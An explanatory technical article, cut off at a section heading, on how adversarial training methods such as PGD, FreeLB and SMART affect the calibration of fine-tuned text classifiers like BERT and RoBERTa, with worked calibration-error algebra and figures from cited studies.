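# How standard adversarial training affects the calibration of text classifiers and language models

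## Calibration and adversarial training in text classification

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or one of twenty discussion groups for a post. Most classifiers also give a probability for the label, and users often rely on it. For example, a moderation team might let the software act alone when the probability is above 95% and send everything else to a human reader. This works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match its actual accuracy, so predictions made at 95% are right about 95% of the time.

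Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered, within a set limit, to increase its loss. Its usual purpose is to keep predictions stable when the input changes slightly, but for text it is often also used to improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. It also changes the probabilities the model assigns to labels. A classifier can predict the right label under attack and still give it a probability that is far too high or too low.

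### Confidence and calibration error

Many text classifiers start from an encoder, a neural network such as BERT or its close relative RoBERTa, which its makers first train on large amounts of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. The last layer of the network gives each class a score, the logit, and the softmax function turns the K logits of a text into K probabilities that sum to one:

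$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

The class with the largest logit is the prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 67%. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities. Doubling the logits raises the confidence to 87% without changing the order of the classes. Accuracy depends on the order of the logits and confidence depends on the differences between them, so training can change one without changing the other.

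Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that later studies of text classifiers took over. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the predictions it makes at confidence p are right with probability p. No finite test set can check this for every value of p. The usual way round the problem is to sort the n test predictions into M bins by confidence and to compare, in each bin, the average confidence with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

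$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of 0.08 means that confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average. The value depends somewhat on the binning (Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, and several later papers used 10), so small differences between papers mean little.

### Why the sign has to stand beside the ECE

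The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of each difference. Suppose three sentiment classifiers, A, B and C, each label the same number of reviews, 100, and give the same confidences, but get different numbers of reviews right.

| Mean confidence in the bin | Predictions | Right (A) | Right (B) | Right (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
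| 0.85 | 40 | 30 | 38 | 30 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| **ECE** | | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| **Confidence gap** | | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |

For each of the three classifiers, the middle bin is exact and the outer bins are off by 0.10, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.08. But A is overconfident and B is underconfident. The confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, distinguishes them because it is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Mean confidence is 0.73 for all three, and accuracy is 0.65 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.73 for C, so the gaps are 0.08, −0.08 and 0. The gap cannot replace the ECE, because C is underconfident on its low-confidence predictions and overconfident on its high-confidence ones, and the two errors cancel.

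One line connects the two measures. By the triangle inequality,

$$|\text{confidence gap}| = \Bigl|\sum_{m}\tfrac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_{m}\tfrac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr| = \mathrm{ECE}$$

so the size of the gap is a lower bound on the ECE, whatever the bins. The two are equal when no bin errs in the opposite direction to the others, and *Overconfidence is Key* (2024), an evaluation of the confidence that language models put into words, treats that equality as the mark of complete over- or underconfidence. The bound is useful in practice. Where a paper prints accuracy and average confidence but no ECE, simple subtraction gives a floor for it.

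A classifier's overconfidence is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate. A classifier with 92% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 8 percentage points. If an attack on its inputs lowers its accuracy to 30%, it can be overconfident by up to 70 points.

Other papers also use signed measures, but their sign conventions differ. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data, always reports a signed calibration error next to the unsigned one, for the reason that classifier C illustrates. In that paper and in *Overconfidence is Key*, a negative number means overconfidence, the reverse of the convention in the table above. The choice of measure can also change a ranking. In *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025), a RoBERTa comment classifier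 is worse calibrated than an image classifier by ECE but better calibrated by the signed version. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids cancellation for two-class models by splitting the calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts, which sum to the whole. For classifier C, each part would be 0.04.

### Temperature scaling

The differences between logits determine the confidence, so the simplest way to correct it is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 67% to 51%, and T = 0.5 raises it to 87%. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on a held-out validation set, without changing the network.

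As a rough guide, a fitted temperature T above 1 means that the logits were too far apart and the model was overconfident overall, while a T below 1 suggests underconfidence. A single T moves every confidence in the same direction, so it can help classifiers A and B but not C, whose low confidences need to rise while its high ones need to fall. A T fitted on one kind of text also may not suit another, such as inputs that an attacker has altered.

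### The min-max objective, and what text does to it

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on the training examples as they stand. The loss is nearly always the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x; θ), where x is the input and y its correct label. Adversarial training puts a second optimization inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\; -\log p(y \mid x+r;\,\theta)\Bigr]$$

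The inner maximization searches for the perturbation r, no larger than ε, that most increases the current model's loss on this example. The outer minimization then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed input, which is called the robust training loss. Many methods add it to the ordinary loss so that the model also trains on clean examples.

The inner maximum cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) approximates it with one step, r = −ε g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the input. This step has length ε and points in the direction in which that probability falls fastest. Random noise of the same length is a much weaker test because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so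 it hardly changes the loss.

All this assumes an input that can change by a small amount, such as the brightness of a pixel. Words are discrete entries in a vocabulary, and no entry lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine". Adversarial training on text therefore requires choosing where to apply the perturbation.

One option is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent words in the network. Embeddings are continuous, so the gradient is available and the objective above applies unchanged, with x as the sequence of embeddings. Miyato and colleagues had to normalize the embeddings first, because the model could otherwise have made them so long that a perturbation of size ε no longer mattered. FreeLB perturbs embeddings in several small steps, and SMART uses such perturbations to penalize changes in the output distribution. The drawback is that a perturbed embedding corresponds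 to no word, so an attacker could not type it. Miyato and colleagues therefore present their method only as a regularizer that smooths the classifier, and do not claim that it defends against an adversary.

The alternative is to replace words with near-synonyms. The altered inputs are then real texts that an attacker can submit, but finding the inner maximum requires a search over combinations of substitutes. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes for each word has 6²⁰ versions, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A substitute may also subtly change the meaning of the text, and with it the correct label.

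The choice between perturbing embeddings and substituting words matters for calibration because it determines which inputs the model's confidence is fitted to. Perturbing embeddings trains the model on points near each text's embedding that don't correspond to any text, while substituting words trains it on a sample of the texts an attack might produce. This difference is not enough to predict how either method will affect confidence on a clean test set.

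### Where ordinary fine-tuning leaves confidence

Any effect of adversarial training on calibration is relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which tends to leave encoders overconfident. As Guo and colleagues describe, a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the cross-entropy by becoming more confident in those correct predictions. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on an example from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the prediction. The training set has hardly any mistakes left for which high confidence would raise the loss, but the model does make mistakes on new text, many of them with the confidence it acquired in training.

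In an early and much-cited study of BERT, *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers on posts from fifteen of the twenty discussion groups in 20 Newsgroups. TextCNN, a small convolutional network without BERT's kind of pre-training, reached 83.9% accuracy with an ECE of 4.0%. BERT reached 87.4% accuracy, but its ECE was more than twice as high, at 9.5%. Kong and colleagues call BERT's predictions over-confident. By the inequality above, its mean confidence was at most 96.9%, and exactly that if every bin was over-confident.

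That result comes from one dataset and should not be generalized to all of them. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning. They found ECEs of only 1.8% to 2.7% on test data from the training domain and 3.6% to 12.6% on data from other domains. The temperatures they fitted for in-domain data were mostly between 1 and 1.4, which suggests mild overconfidence. Kong and colleagues attribute the miscalibration they found to training a very large model on few labelled examples. Differences in training set size may well explain part of the disagreement between the two papers, though neither tests this.

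He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognize duplicate questions from Quora and recorded its average confidence during training. Confidence rose on Quora questions and on paraphrases from Twitter, and it exceeded accuracy by more on the Twitter data. It rose most on Wikipedia passages, to which the task does not apply, reaching nearly 100% after three passes through the training data.

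Recent measurements suggest that the problem persists. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on social-media posts labelled with joy, sadness, anger or fear. Averaged over the datasets, the encoders' ECEs were 0.129 and 0.134 on the domain they were trained for, and 0.226 and 0.195 on other datasets. The mean fitted temperature was 2.8, meaning the logits were nearly three times too far apart, and scaling reduced the in-domain ECE to about 0.05. On other datasets, a temperature fitted on the training domain reduced the ECE only to between 0.10 and 0.12, while one fitted on the target data reduced it to 0.059. These figures cover only emotion labels, which human annotators apply by different conventions from one dataset to the next, so they are probably at the high end. *Linear Probing Provides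 Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports much lower ECEs, between 0.002 and 0.033, for a fine-tuned RoBERTa that separates machine-written from human text.

Overconfidence varies greatly with the task and can reverse. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, a newer encoder, on short messages such as support tickets. With clean labels the model was overconfident, with an ECE of 7.0% at 86.9% accuracy. When they gave a training set of only 143 messages as many updates as the full set of 2,818, the ECE rose from 6.7% to 20.6%, which fits the mechanism that Guo and colleagues describe. They then replaced a share of the training labels with wrong ones, so that training no longer rewarded certainty. In every such run the model became underconfident, with mean confidence below accuracy on the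 correctly labelled test set. Part of this reversal may come from fitting temperatures on a slice of the same corrupted data. The study also used only messages and labels generated by language models.

Adversarial training also makes the training data harder, by perturbing it. If the perturbations keep the robust training loss well above zero, extreme confidence does less to reduce the loss, and the model may become less overconfident on clean text, or even underconfident. But adversarial training could also raise confidence on clean text, because a model can push its logits further apart to keep the correct label ahead under every permitted perturbation, and clean text then gets the full margin. Experiments need to measure whether adversarial training brings confidence closer to accuracy on clean text, and whether it does the same on attacked text, where accuracy is lower and there is more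 room for overconfidence. They also need to show whether any remaining mismatch is overconfidence or underconfidence.

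## FreeLB and projected gradient training on word embeddings

Projected gradient descent (PGD) training and FreeLB both perturb the embeddings of a training text in several small steps, then train the model to give the perturbed text its original label. PGD training comes from image recognition, where it is used to protect models against attacks and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) adapted it to encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa to raise accuracy on clean text. FreeLB raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the much larger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. They did not report calibration, so the evidence on confidence comes partly from losses they published for another purpose and partly from a later study of film reviews.

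### The two algorithms

Let X be the matrix of a text's embeddings, with one row for each word or word piece, and let δ be a perturbation of the same shape. The perturbation changes only these embeddings, not the vectors that encode word positions. The size of δ is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A single limit ε applies to the whole text, so the search can concentrate most of the perturbation on one or two words.

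The search begins at a random point near the text. Each of the N entries of δ₀ is a random number between −ε and ε, divided by √N, which gives δ₀ a length of about 0.58ε. The search then takes K steps uphill on the loss:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right),\qquad g(\delta_t)=\nabla_{\delta}\,L\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\bigr)$$

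Here f_θ is the model, y is the correct label and L is the cross-entropy. Dividing the gradient g by its norm gives every step the length α, however steep the loss is. The projection Π leaves δ unchanged if it lies inside the ball of radius ε, and otherwise shrinks it to length ε. Miyato and colleagues' method takes one such step, without the random start.

PGD training updates the model's parameters once, using the gradient of the loss with respect to those parameters only at the end point of the search, X + δ_K. The search takes K forward and backward passes through the network, whereas an ordinary update takes one in total.

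FreeLB puts the intermediate points to use. The backward pass that gives the gradient for δ can also give the gradient for the parameters θ at almost no extra cost. FreeLB collects these parameter gradients along the way and makes one update with their average, where τ is the learning rate:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_{\theta}\,L\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\bigr)$$

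FreeLB has the effect of training on a batch K times as large, which gives the method its name ("free large-batch"), but each update still requires K passes. Zhu and colleagues used two or three steps on GLUE, so their training needed roughly two or three times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning.

FreeLB sums the gradients at δ₀ through δ_{K−1}, so it never trains on δ_K, the last point of the search. The first perturbation, δ₀, is only random noise. At K = 2, half of the gradient comes from the text with this noise and half from the text after one gradient ascent step. FreeLB therefore trains on weaker adversarial examples on average than PGD with the same settings, and these should be easier to fit.

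Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so each step of the search would normally try to increase the loss of a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the same units switched off for all K steps. On RTE, a small inference task, this raised median accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

If mean confidence doesn't move, a gain of 2.5 points in accuracy also takes 2.5 points off an overconfident model's confidence gap.

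### What happens when the model fits every perturbed example

Adding a perturbation leaves the target unchanged. A positive review keeps a target of 100% positive at every point X + δ in the ball. More confidence in a correct prediction therefore lowers the loss throughout the ball, as it does on clean text in ordinary fine-tuning. The ball also contains the unperturbed text, at δ = 0, so

$$-\log p(y\mid X;\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\varepsilon}\,-\log p(y\mid X+\delta;\theta).$$

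To bring the right-hand side close to zero, a model must give the correct label a probability close to 1 on the clean training text and everywhere around it.

A linear classifier with two classes shows how this can increase the logits. Let w be its weight vector, and let a training text lie on the correct side of the decision boundary at distance d. The difference between the two logits is then ‖w‖d. The worst perturbation moves the text straight towards the boundary, which reduces the distance to d − ε, so the robust training loss on that text is

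$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-\|w\|(d-\varepsilon)}\bigr).$$

If d is greater than ε for every training text, longer weights always lower this loss. Ordinary training on separable data has the same property, but adversarial training needs longer weights to reach a given loss. For example, with d = 1 and ‖w‖ = 4, the ordinary loss is 0.018 and the confidence is 98.2%. With ε = 0.2, the robust loss reaches 0.018 only at ‖w‖ = 5, where the confidence on the clean text is 99.3%. Like temperature scaling with T = 0.8, the longer weights multiply the logit difference of every text by 1.25, including test texts that the classifier gets wrong.

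If some training texts lie within ε of the decision boundary, larger weights raise the loss on those texts, so training can settle at moderate confidence. This is the usual explanation for underconfident models.

Unlike the linear classifier, a deep encoder can flatten its output around each training text, so that a perturbation barely changes the logits and the clean logits don't need to grow. Ordinary fine-tuning already leaves the clean training loss near zero, so adversarial training may have little confidence left to add. The mechanism gives a reason to expect higher confidence, but the size of the increase depends on whether encoders fit all the perturbed examples and on how much of the resulting confidence carries over to new text.

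### Pretrained encoders fit the perturbed training set

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, a set of about 67,000 training sentences labelled as positive or negative. They used FreeLB and two related methods: TAVAT, which sets perturbations for individual tokens, and InfoBERT, which adds terms from information theory. Each method took ten ascent steps. Over 100 passes through the data, they recorded the loss separately on perturbed training and test sentences.

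With all three methods, the robust training loss fell to about zero within a few passes over the training data, while the robust test loss rose throughout training. Earlier work on image recognition had found that robust test loss starts to rise only after the learning rate drops, well into training. Zhu and Rao obtained similar curves on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, and with DeBERTa-v3-base, a newer encoder. Each of their results comes from a single run.

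They then attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points. For FreeLB and TAVAT, the loss stayed small and accuracy was close to 100%, so the models had fitted a region around each training sentence, not just the perturbed points they had seen. InfoBERT did somewhat worse. But when the new attack took more than about ten steps, the number used in training, the loss began to rise and accuracy began to fall.

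Their settings help explain where that edge lies. The perturbation was nominally limited to 1, but with a starting magnitude of 0.02 and ten normalized steps of 0.01, it can reach at most 0.12. The projection therefore never takes effect, and the number of steps determines the actual radius.

Test loss can rise because a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that accuracy on perturbed test sentences stays at 80% while the average loss climbs from 0.5 to 1.0, and that correct predictions contribute almost nothing to the loss. The average loss on each error then rises from 2.5 to 5. In a two-class task, this is equivalent to confidence in the wrong label rising from 92% to 99.3% on a typical error. Zhu and Rao did not measure confidence, so its rise is only an inference from the loss, which falling accuracy would also raise.

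Their remedy rests on the same reading. They describe the models' predictions as overconfident and add flooding, which replaces the training loss J₀ with

$$J = |J_0 - b| + b.$$

Once the loss falls below the chosen level b, the gradient changes sign and the update pushes the loss back up. At b = 0.1, the (geometric) mean probability of the correct label on perturbed training text stays around 90%, whereas unrestricted training would bring it to nearly 100%. With this setting, the robust test loss stayed low and stopped rising. Stronger weight decay and moderate dropout did not stop the rise. Dropout of 70% or more did, but left accuracy low.

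On clean SST-2 sentences, flooding raised the FreeLB model's accuracy from 92.32% to 92.66%, a gain of three sentences out of the 872 in the evaluation set. Under TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, accuracy rose from 8.94% to 11.93%. Whether flooding also brings confidence closer to accuracy is an open question, since setting the training loss floor b too high could just as easily make the model underconfident.

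### Confidence on text the models get right

The FreeLB experiments contain some information about confidence on clean text. To compare the stability of RoBERTa-large models trained ordinarily, with PGD and with FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues reported each model's median clean loss on the development examples that all three classified correctly. On a correct prediction, the loss is minus the logarithm of the confidence, so the median confidence is exp(−median loss), which gives the percentages below.

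| Task | Examples | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 227 | 99.96% | 99.94% | 99.96% |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 850 | 99.95% | 95.73% | 99.93% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 355 | 99.81% | 99.46% | 99.73% |

On a typical correct example, FreeLB leaves confidence about the same as ordinary fine-tuning does. PGD lowers it on all three tasks, but noticeably only on CoLA. The PGD model scored slightly higher on CoLA than the ordinary model (70.84 against 69.91), so its lower confidence was not due to a failed training run. The two methods may differ because FreeLB's training inputs are milder, but with only one model per method, the evidence for any explanation is weak.

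Zhu and colleagues also used 2,000 ascent steps to search the neighbourhood of each example for the point of highest loss. For FreeLB models, the median increase in loss was between 0.00014 and 0.0036, so their near-total confidence on a typical example barely changes across its neighbourhood. But the ordinary models' median increases were also small, at 0.0005 to 0.010. The models differed more on less typical examples. On RTE, with neighbourhoods sized to suit the FreeLB model, the standard deviation of the increase was 1.51 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for FreeLB. With neighbourhoods sized to suit the PGD model, the figures were 1.43 and 1.11.

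These figures do not show how well calibrated the models are, because they include only correct predictions, and overconfidence depends on how confident a model is when it is wrong. They do rule out the idea that embedding perturbations make RoBERTa-large's confidence generally low on clean text, since the typical correct prediction stayed above 99% confidence outside CoLA.

### Confidence and accuracy on film reviews

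*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports mean confidence over a whole test set. It mainly examines how extreme confidence can make a model look more robust than it is. Raina, Tan and colleagues produced this confidence by normalizing the parameter gradients during training. They also trained comparison models without the normalization, which show the effect of adversarial training by itself.

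The confidence figures are for DeBERTa-base on Rotten Tomatoes, a two-class dataset of film reviews with about 8,500 training examples and 1,070 test examples. Every model trained for five epochs at the same learning rate. PGD training started from a perturbation of magnitude 0.05 and took five normalized ascent steps of length 0.03. The perturbation could therefore not exceed 0.20, so the limit of 1.0 on its magnitude had no effect, as in Zhu and Rao's experiments.

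The comparison includes two other embedding methods. ASCC limits its perturbations to combinations of the vectors of a word's synonyms. DDi-AT runs the PGD search several times for each text and combines the resulting parameter gradients into one direction meant to lower the loss at all the points found. The confidence gaps in the last column are differences between the published averages. The ± figures are the published spreads across training runs with different random seeds.

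| Training (clean reviews) | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 ± 0.30 | 97.08 ± 0.26 | +8.1 |
| PGD | 88.24 ± 0.73 | 97.56 ± 0.42 | +9.3 |
| ASCC | 87.77 ± 0.36 | 97.50 ± 0.24 | +9.7 |
| DDi-AT | 88.20 ± 0.55 | 96.98 ± 0.42 | +8.8 |

All four models are overconfident, and the adversarially trained ones are slightly more so than the ordinary one, mostly because they are less accurate. PGD training widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 1.2 points, of which 0.7 came from lower accuracy (about eight reviews in this test set) and 0.5 from higher confidence. ASCC widened it by 1.6 points, of which 1.2 came from lower accuracy. With DDi-AT, confidence was, if anything, slightly lower than in ordinary training.

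The PGD result is weak because of the variation between seeds. If accuracy and confidence vary independently from seed to seed, and each average covers three seeds, the difference of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 0.5, and with so few runs chance could easily produce it. The difference for ASCC, 1.6 points with a standard error of about 0.3, is harder to attribute to seed variation, though this estimate also assumes independence. The differences in confidence alone are no more than about twice their standard errors. Raina and colleagues report no test of any of these differences, since they were looking for much larger ones.

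The gaps are also only a lower bound on the ECE. An upper bound follows from splitting the ECE into an overconfident part O and an underconfident part U. The ECE is O + U and the gap is O − U, so the ECE equals the gap plus 2U. Accuracy in a bin cannot exceed 100%, so U cannot exceed 1 minus the mean confidence, and

$$\text{conf}-\text{acc}\;\le\;\mathrm{ECE}\;\le\;2-\text{acc}-\text{conf}.$$

The ECE lies between 8.1% and 14.0% for the ordinary model, between 9.3% and 14.2% for PGD, and between 9.7% and 14.7% for ASCC. These ranges overlap too much to tell from the published averages which model has the lowest ECE.

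Raina and colleagues report an ECE of 48.82% for the ordinary model, which is far outside the possible range for predictions with this accuracy and confidence. Subtracting it from the mean confidence leaves about 48%, close to chance accuracy on two classes, so the calculation may have used the wrong labels or predictions. The same table has no row for PGD, ASCC or FreeLB. The confidence gap is the safer measure here.

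### The same models under attack

Raina and colleagues also attacked the test reviews with PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms, starting with the words that most affect the prediction. They ran the attack against each model separately, so the attacked texts differ from row to row.

| Training (attacked reviews) | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.42 ± 0.62 | 86.04 ± 0.68 | +65.6 |
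| PGD | 26.70 ± 0.87 | 87.25 ± 0.59 | +60.6 |
| ASCC | 23.50 ± 0.77 | 86.99 ± 0.43 | +63.5 |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by 5.1 points with PGD and by 2.1 with ASCC. The reduction with PGD is several times larger than the spread over seeds would explain, while the one with ASCC is less certain. The models became less overconfident because their accuracy rose by 6.3 points with PGD and 3.1 with ASCC, while their confidence rose by only about one point in each case.

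A little more algebra shows how little the errors changed. Mean confidence is an average over right and wrong predictions, and the right ones contribute at most 100% each. So the mean confidence of the wrong predictions must satisfy

$$\text{conf}_{\text{wrong}}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{conf}-\text{acc}}{1-\text{acc}}.$$

On attacked reviews this minimum is 82.5% for the ordinary model, 82.6% for PGD and 83.0% for ASCC. With any of the three, it would be hard to tell from confidence alone that a review had been misclassified. On clean reviews the minimum is 74% for the ordinary model and 79% for PGD. These are lower bounds, and the true averages may differ more than the bounds do.

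All these figures assume that the published accuracy and the published confidence were computed on the same attacked texts. If the average confidence excluded reviews that the model had misclassified before the attack, or reviews on which the attack failed, the subtraction would compare different sets of reviews. Raina and colleagues say only that they used PWWS to attack the test set.

Adversarial training also does not always improve accuracy on attacked text. On AG News, PGD training raised accuracy under PWWS from 42.3% to 59.6%. On a set of tweets labelled with six emotions, PGD training lowered accuracy from 11.8% to 10.0%, and FreeLB lowered it to 10.2%. Overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate, so with PGD training its upper limit fell by 17 points on the news articles and rose by nearly two on the tweets. Without confidence figures for these datasets, only these limits can be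 compared.

One likely reason for such uneven results is that the perturbations in training differ from those in the attack. Zhu and colleagues describe their adversary as strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can move embeddings to points that correspond to no word. That holds only if the ball of allowed perturbations also contains the edits. Replacing a word moves its embedding to that of another word, which may lie well outside a ball of radius 0.2, and high confidence within such a ball around each training text is little evidence of how the model will treat texts outside it. Raina and colleagues note that others have blamed the limited success of embedding-space training on this kind of mismatch.

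### FreeLB's place in the comparison

Raina and colleagues report FreeLB's accuracy but omit the method from their main confidence table. On Rotten Tomatoes, its clean accuracy was 88.74%, between ordinary training and PGD, and its accuracy under the PWWS attack was 24.55%. Because mean confidence cannot exceed 100%, FreeLB's overconfidence on clean reviews is at most 11.3 points. Its mean confidence would have to be 96.9% to match the ordinary model's gap of 8.1 points.

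Indirect evidence suggests that the FreeLB model's confidence was in the ordinary range. Raina and colleagues repeated the attacks after rescaling each model's logits with a fitted temperature. For models with confidence close to 100%, this lowered accuracy under PWWS by tens of points, because the attack could then find adversarial texts it had missed before. For FreeLB trained without gradient normalization, accuracy went from 24.55% to 24.35%, well within the spread over seeds. The ordinary and PGD models changed just as little. This makes extreme overconfidence in the FreeLB model unlikely, but the test cannot distinguish a mean confidence of 95% from one of 98%. On a task with 89% accuracy, that difference would determine whether FreeLB had improved calibration or made it worse.

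## SMART and virtual adversarial training

FreeLB trains a model to predict the original label for every perturbed text. Virtual adversarial training and SMART don't use the label in this part of the training and require only that the prediction stay the same. They look for the small change to the embeddings that most alters the model's output probabilities, then penalize the difference between the outputs before and after the change. Although this penalty doesn't directly reward certainty, the few measurements on text give little evidence that it produces better calibrated models than FreeLB does. The algebra of the penalty helps explain why.

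### The smoothness penalty

Miyato and colleagues brought virtual adversarial training to text in the same paper as their one-step adversarial training. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, were the first to use this kind of penalty for fine-tuning pretrained language models. In both cases training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a smoothness penalty:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[-\log p(y_i\mid X_i;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\bigl(p(\cdot\mid X_i;\theta),\;p(\cdot\mid X_i+\delta;\theta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

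Here p(· | X; θ) is the full set of class probabilities for a text with embeddings X, and λ is the weight of the penalty. D measures how much two sets of probabilities P and Q differ. SMART uses the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P,Q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}+\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Miyato and colleagues use only the first sum. They also treat the clean prediction as a constant when they compute the gradient, so their penalty pulls the perturbed output towards the clean one. In SMART's formula, both outputs can move.

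The label y appears only in the ordinary loss. Suppose a model gives a review an 80% probability of being positive, and the worst perturbation lowers this to 70%. If the review is positive, FreeLB's loss at the perturbed point is −log 0.7 = 0.36, and it reaches zero only when the probability there reaches 100%. The smoothness penalty is 0.054, and it reaches zero when the two probabilities are equal, whatever their value. If the review is negative, FreeLB's loss at the same point is 1.20, and reducing it moves the model towards the correct label. The smoothness penalty is still 0.054, and reducing it only makes the wrong prediction more stable.

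The search for δ needs a random starting point. D is zero at δ = 0 and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't show which direction increases D. Miyato and colleagues therefore add a tiny random displacement, compute the gradient there and take a single step of length ε along it. SMART also starts from random noise and takes one step.

*TAVAT* (2020) uses the term "virtual adversarial training" more broadly, for gradient-based perturbations of embeddings in general, and so counts FreeLB as a virtual method.

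### How the penalty acts on confidence

With two classes the symmetrized divergence has a simple form. Let p and q be the probabilities of the first class before and after the perturbation, and let m and m′ be the corresponding differences between the two logits. Then

$$D=(p-q)(m-m')\;\approx\;p(1-p)\,(m-m')^2,$$

where the approximation holds for small perturbations. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. The same shift in the logits therefore costs 25 times less when the model is nearly certain. A model can lower the penalty by making its logits less sensitive to the input, or by becoming so confident that the sensitivity hardly affects its probabilities.

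The linear classifier used above to explain FreeLB shows both possibilities, again with a training text at distance d = 1 from the decision boundary and ε = 0.2:

| ‖w‖ | Confidence on clean text | Ordinary loss | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

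The penalty is zero when the output is constant, rises to a maximum at a confidence between 90% and 95%, and then falls back towards zero. Jiang and colleagues used a weight λ between 1 and 5, and in that range the total of the two losses still falls from each row to the next. Training therefore keeps pushing confidence towards 100%, though more slowly at first.

A heavy penalty can instead make the classifier badly underconfident. At λ = 100, as the weights get longer, the total loss falls to a minimum, rises above 2, and then falls again. A classifier that starts with short weights would settle at that minimum, where it would classify every training text correctly but with only about 56% confidence. Increasing ε has a similar effect to increasing λ, because the penalty grows with the square of ε for small perturbations.

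A deep encoder can also keep its output nearly constant around each input, as it can under FreeLB, while the ordinary loss raises the predicted probability to nearly 100%, so the model is both smooth and overconfident.

SMART's published settings allow relatively small perturbations. Jiang and colleagues let each entry of the embeddings change by at most 0.00001. For a text of 100 word pieces in BERT-base, whose embeddings have 768 entries each, this limits the length of the whole perturbation to about 0.003. Zhu and Rao's FreeLB experiments allowed lengths of up to 0.12, about forty times as large. The comparison is rough because models differ in sensitivity, but it gives no reason to expect SMART to flatten predictions at these settings.

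### The proximal update

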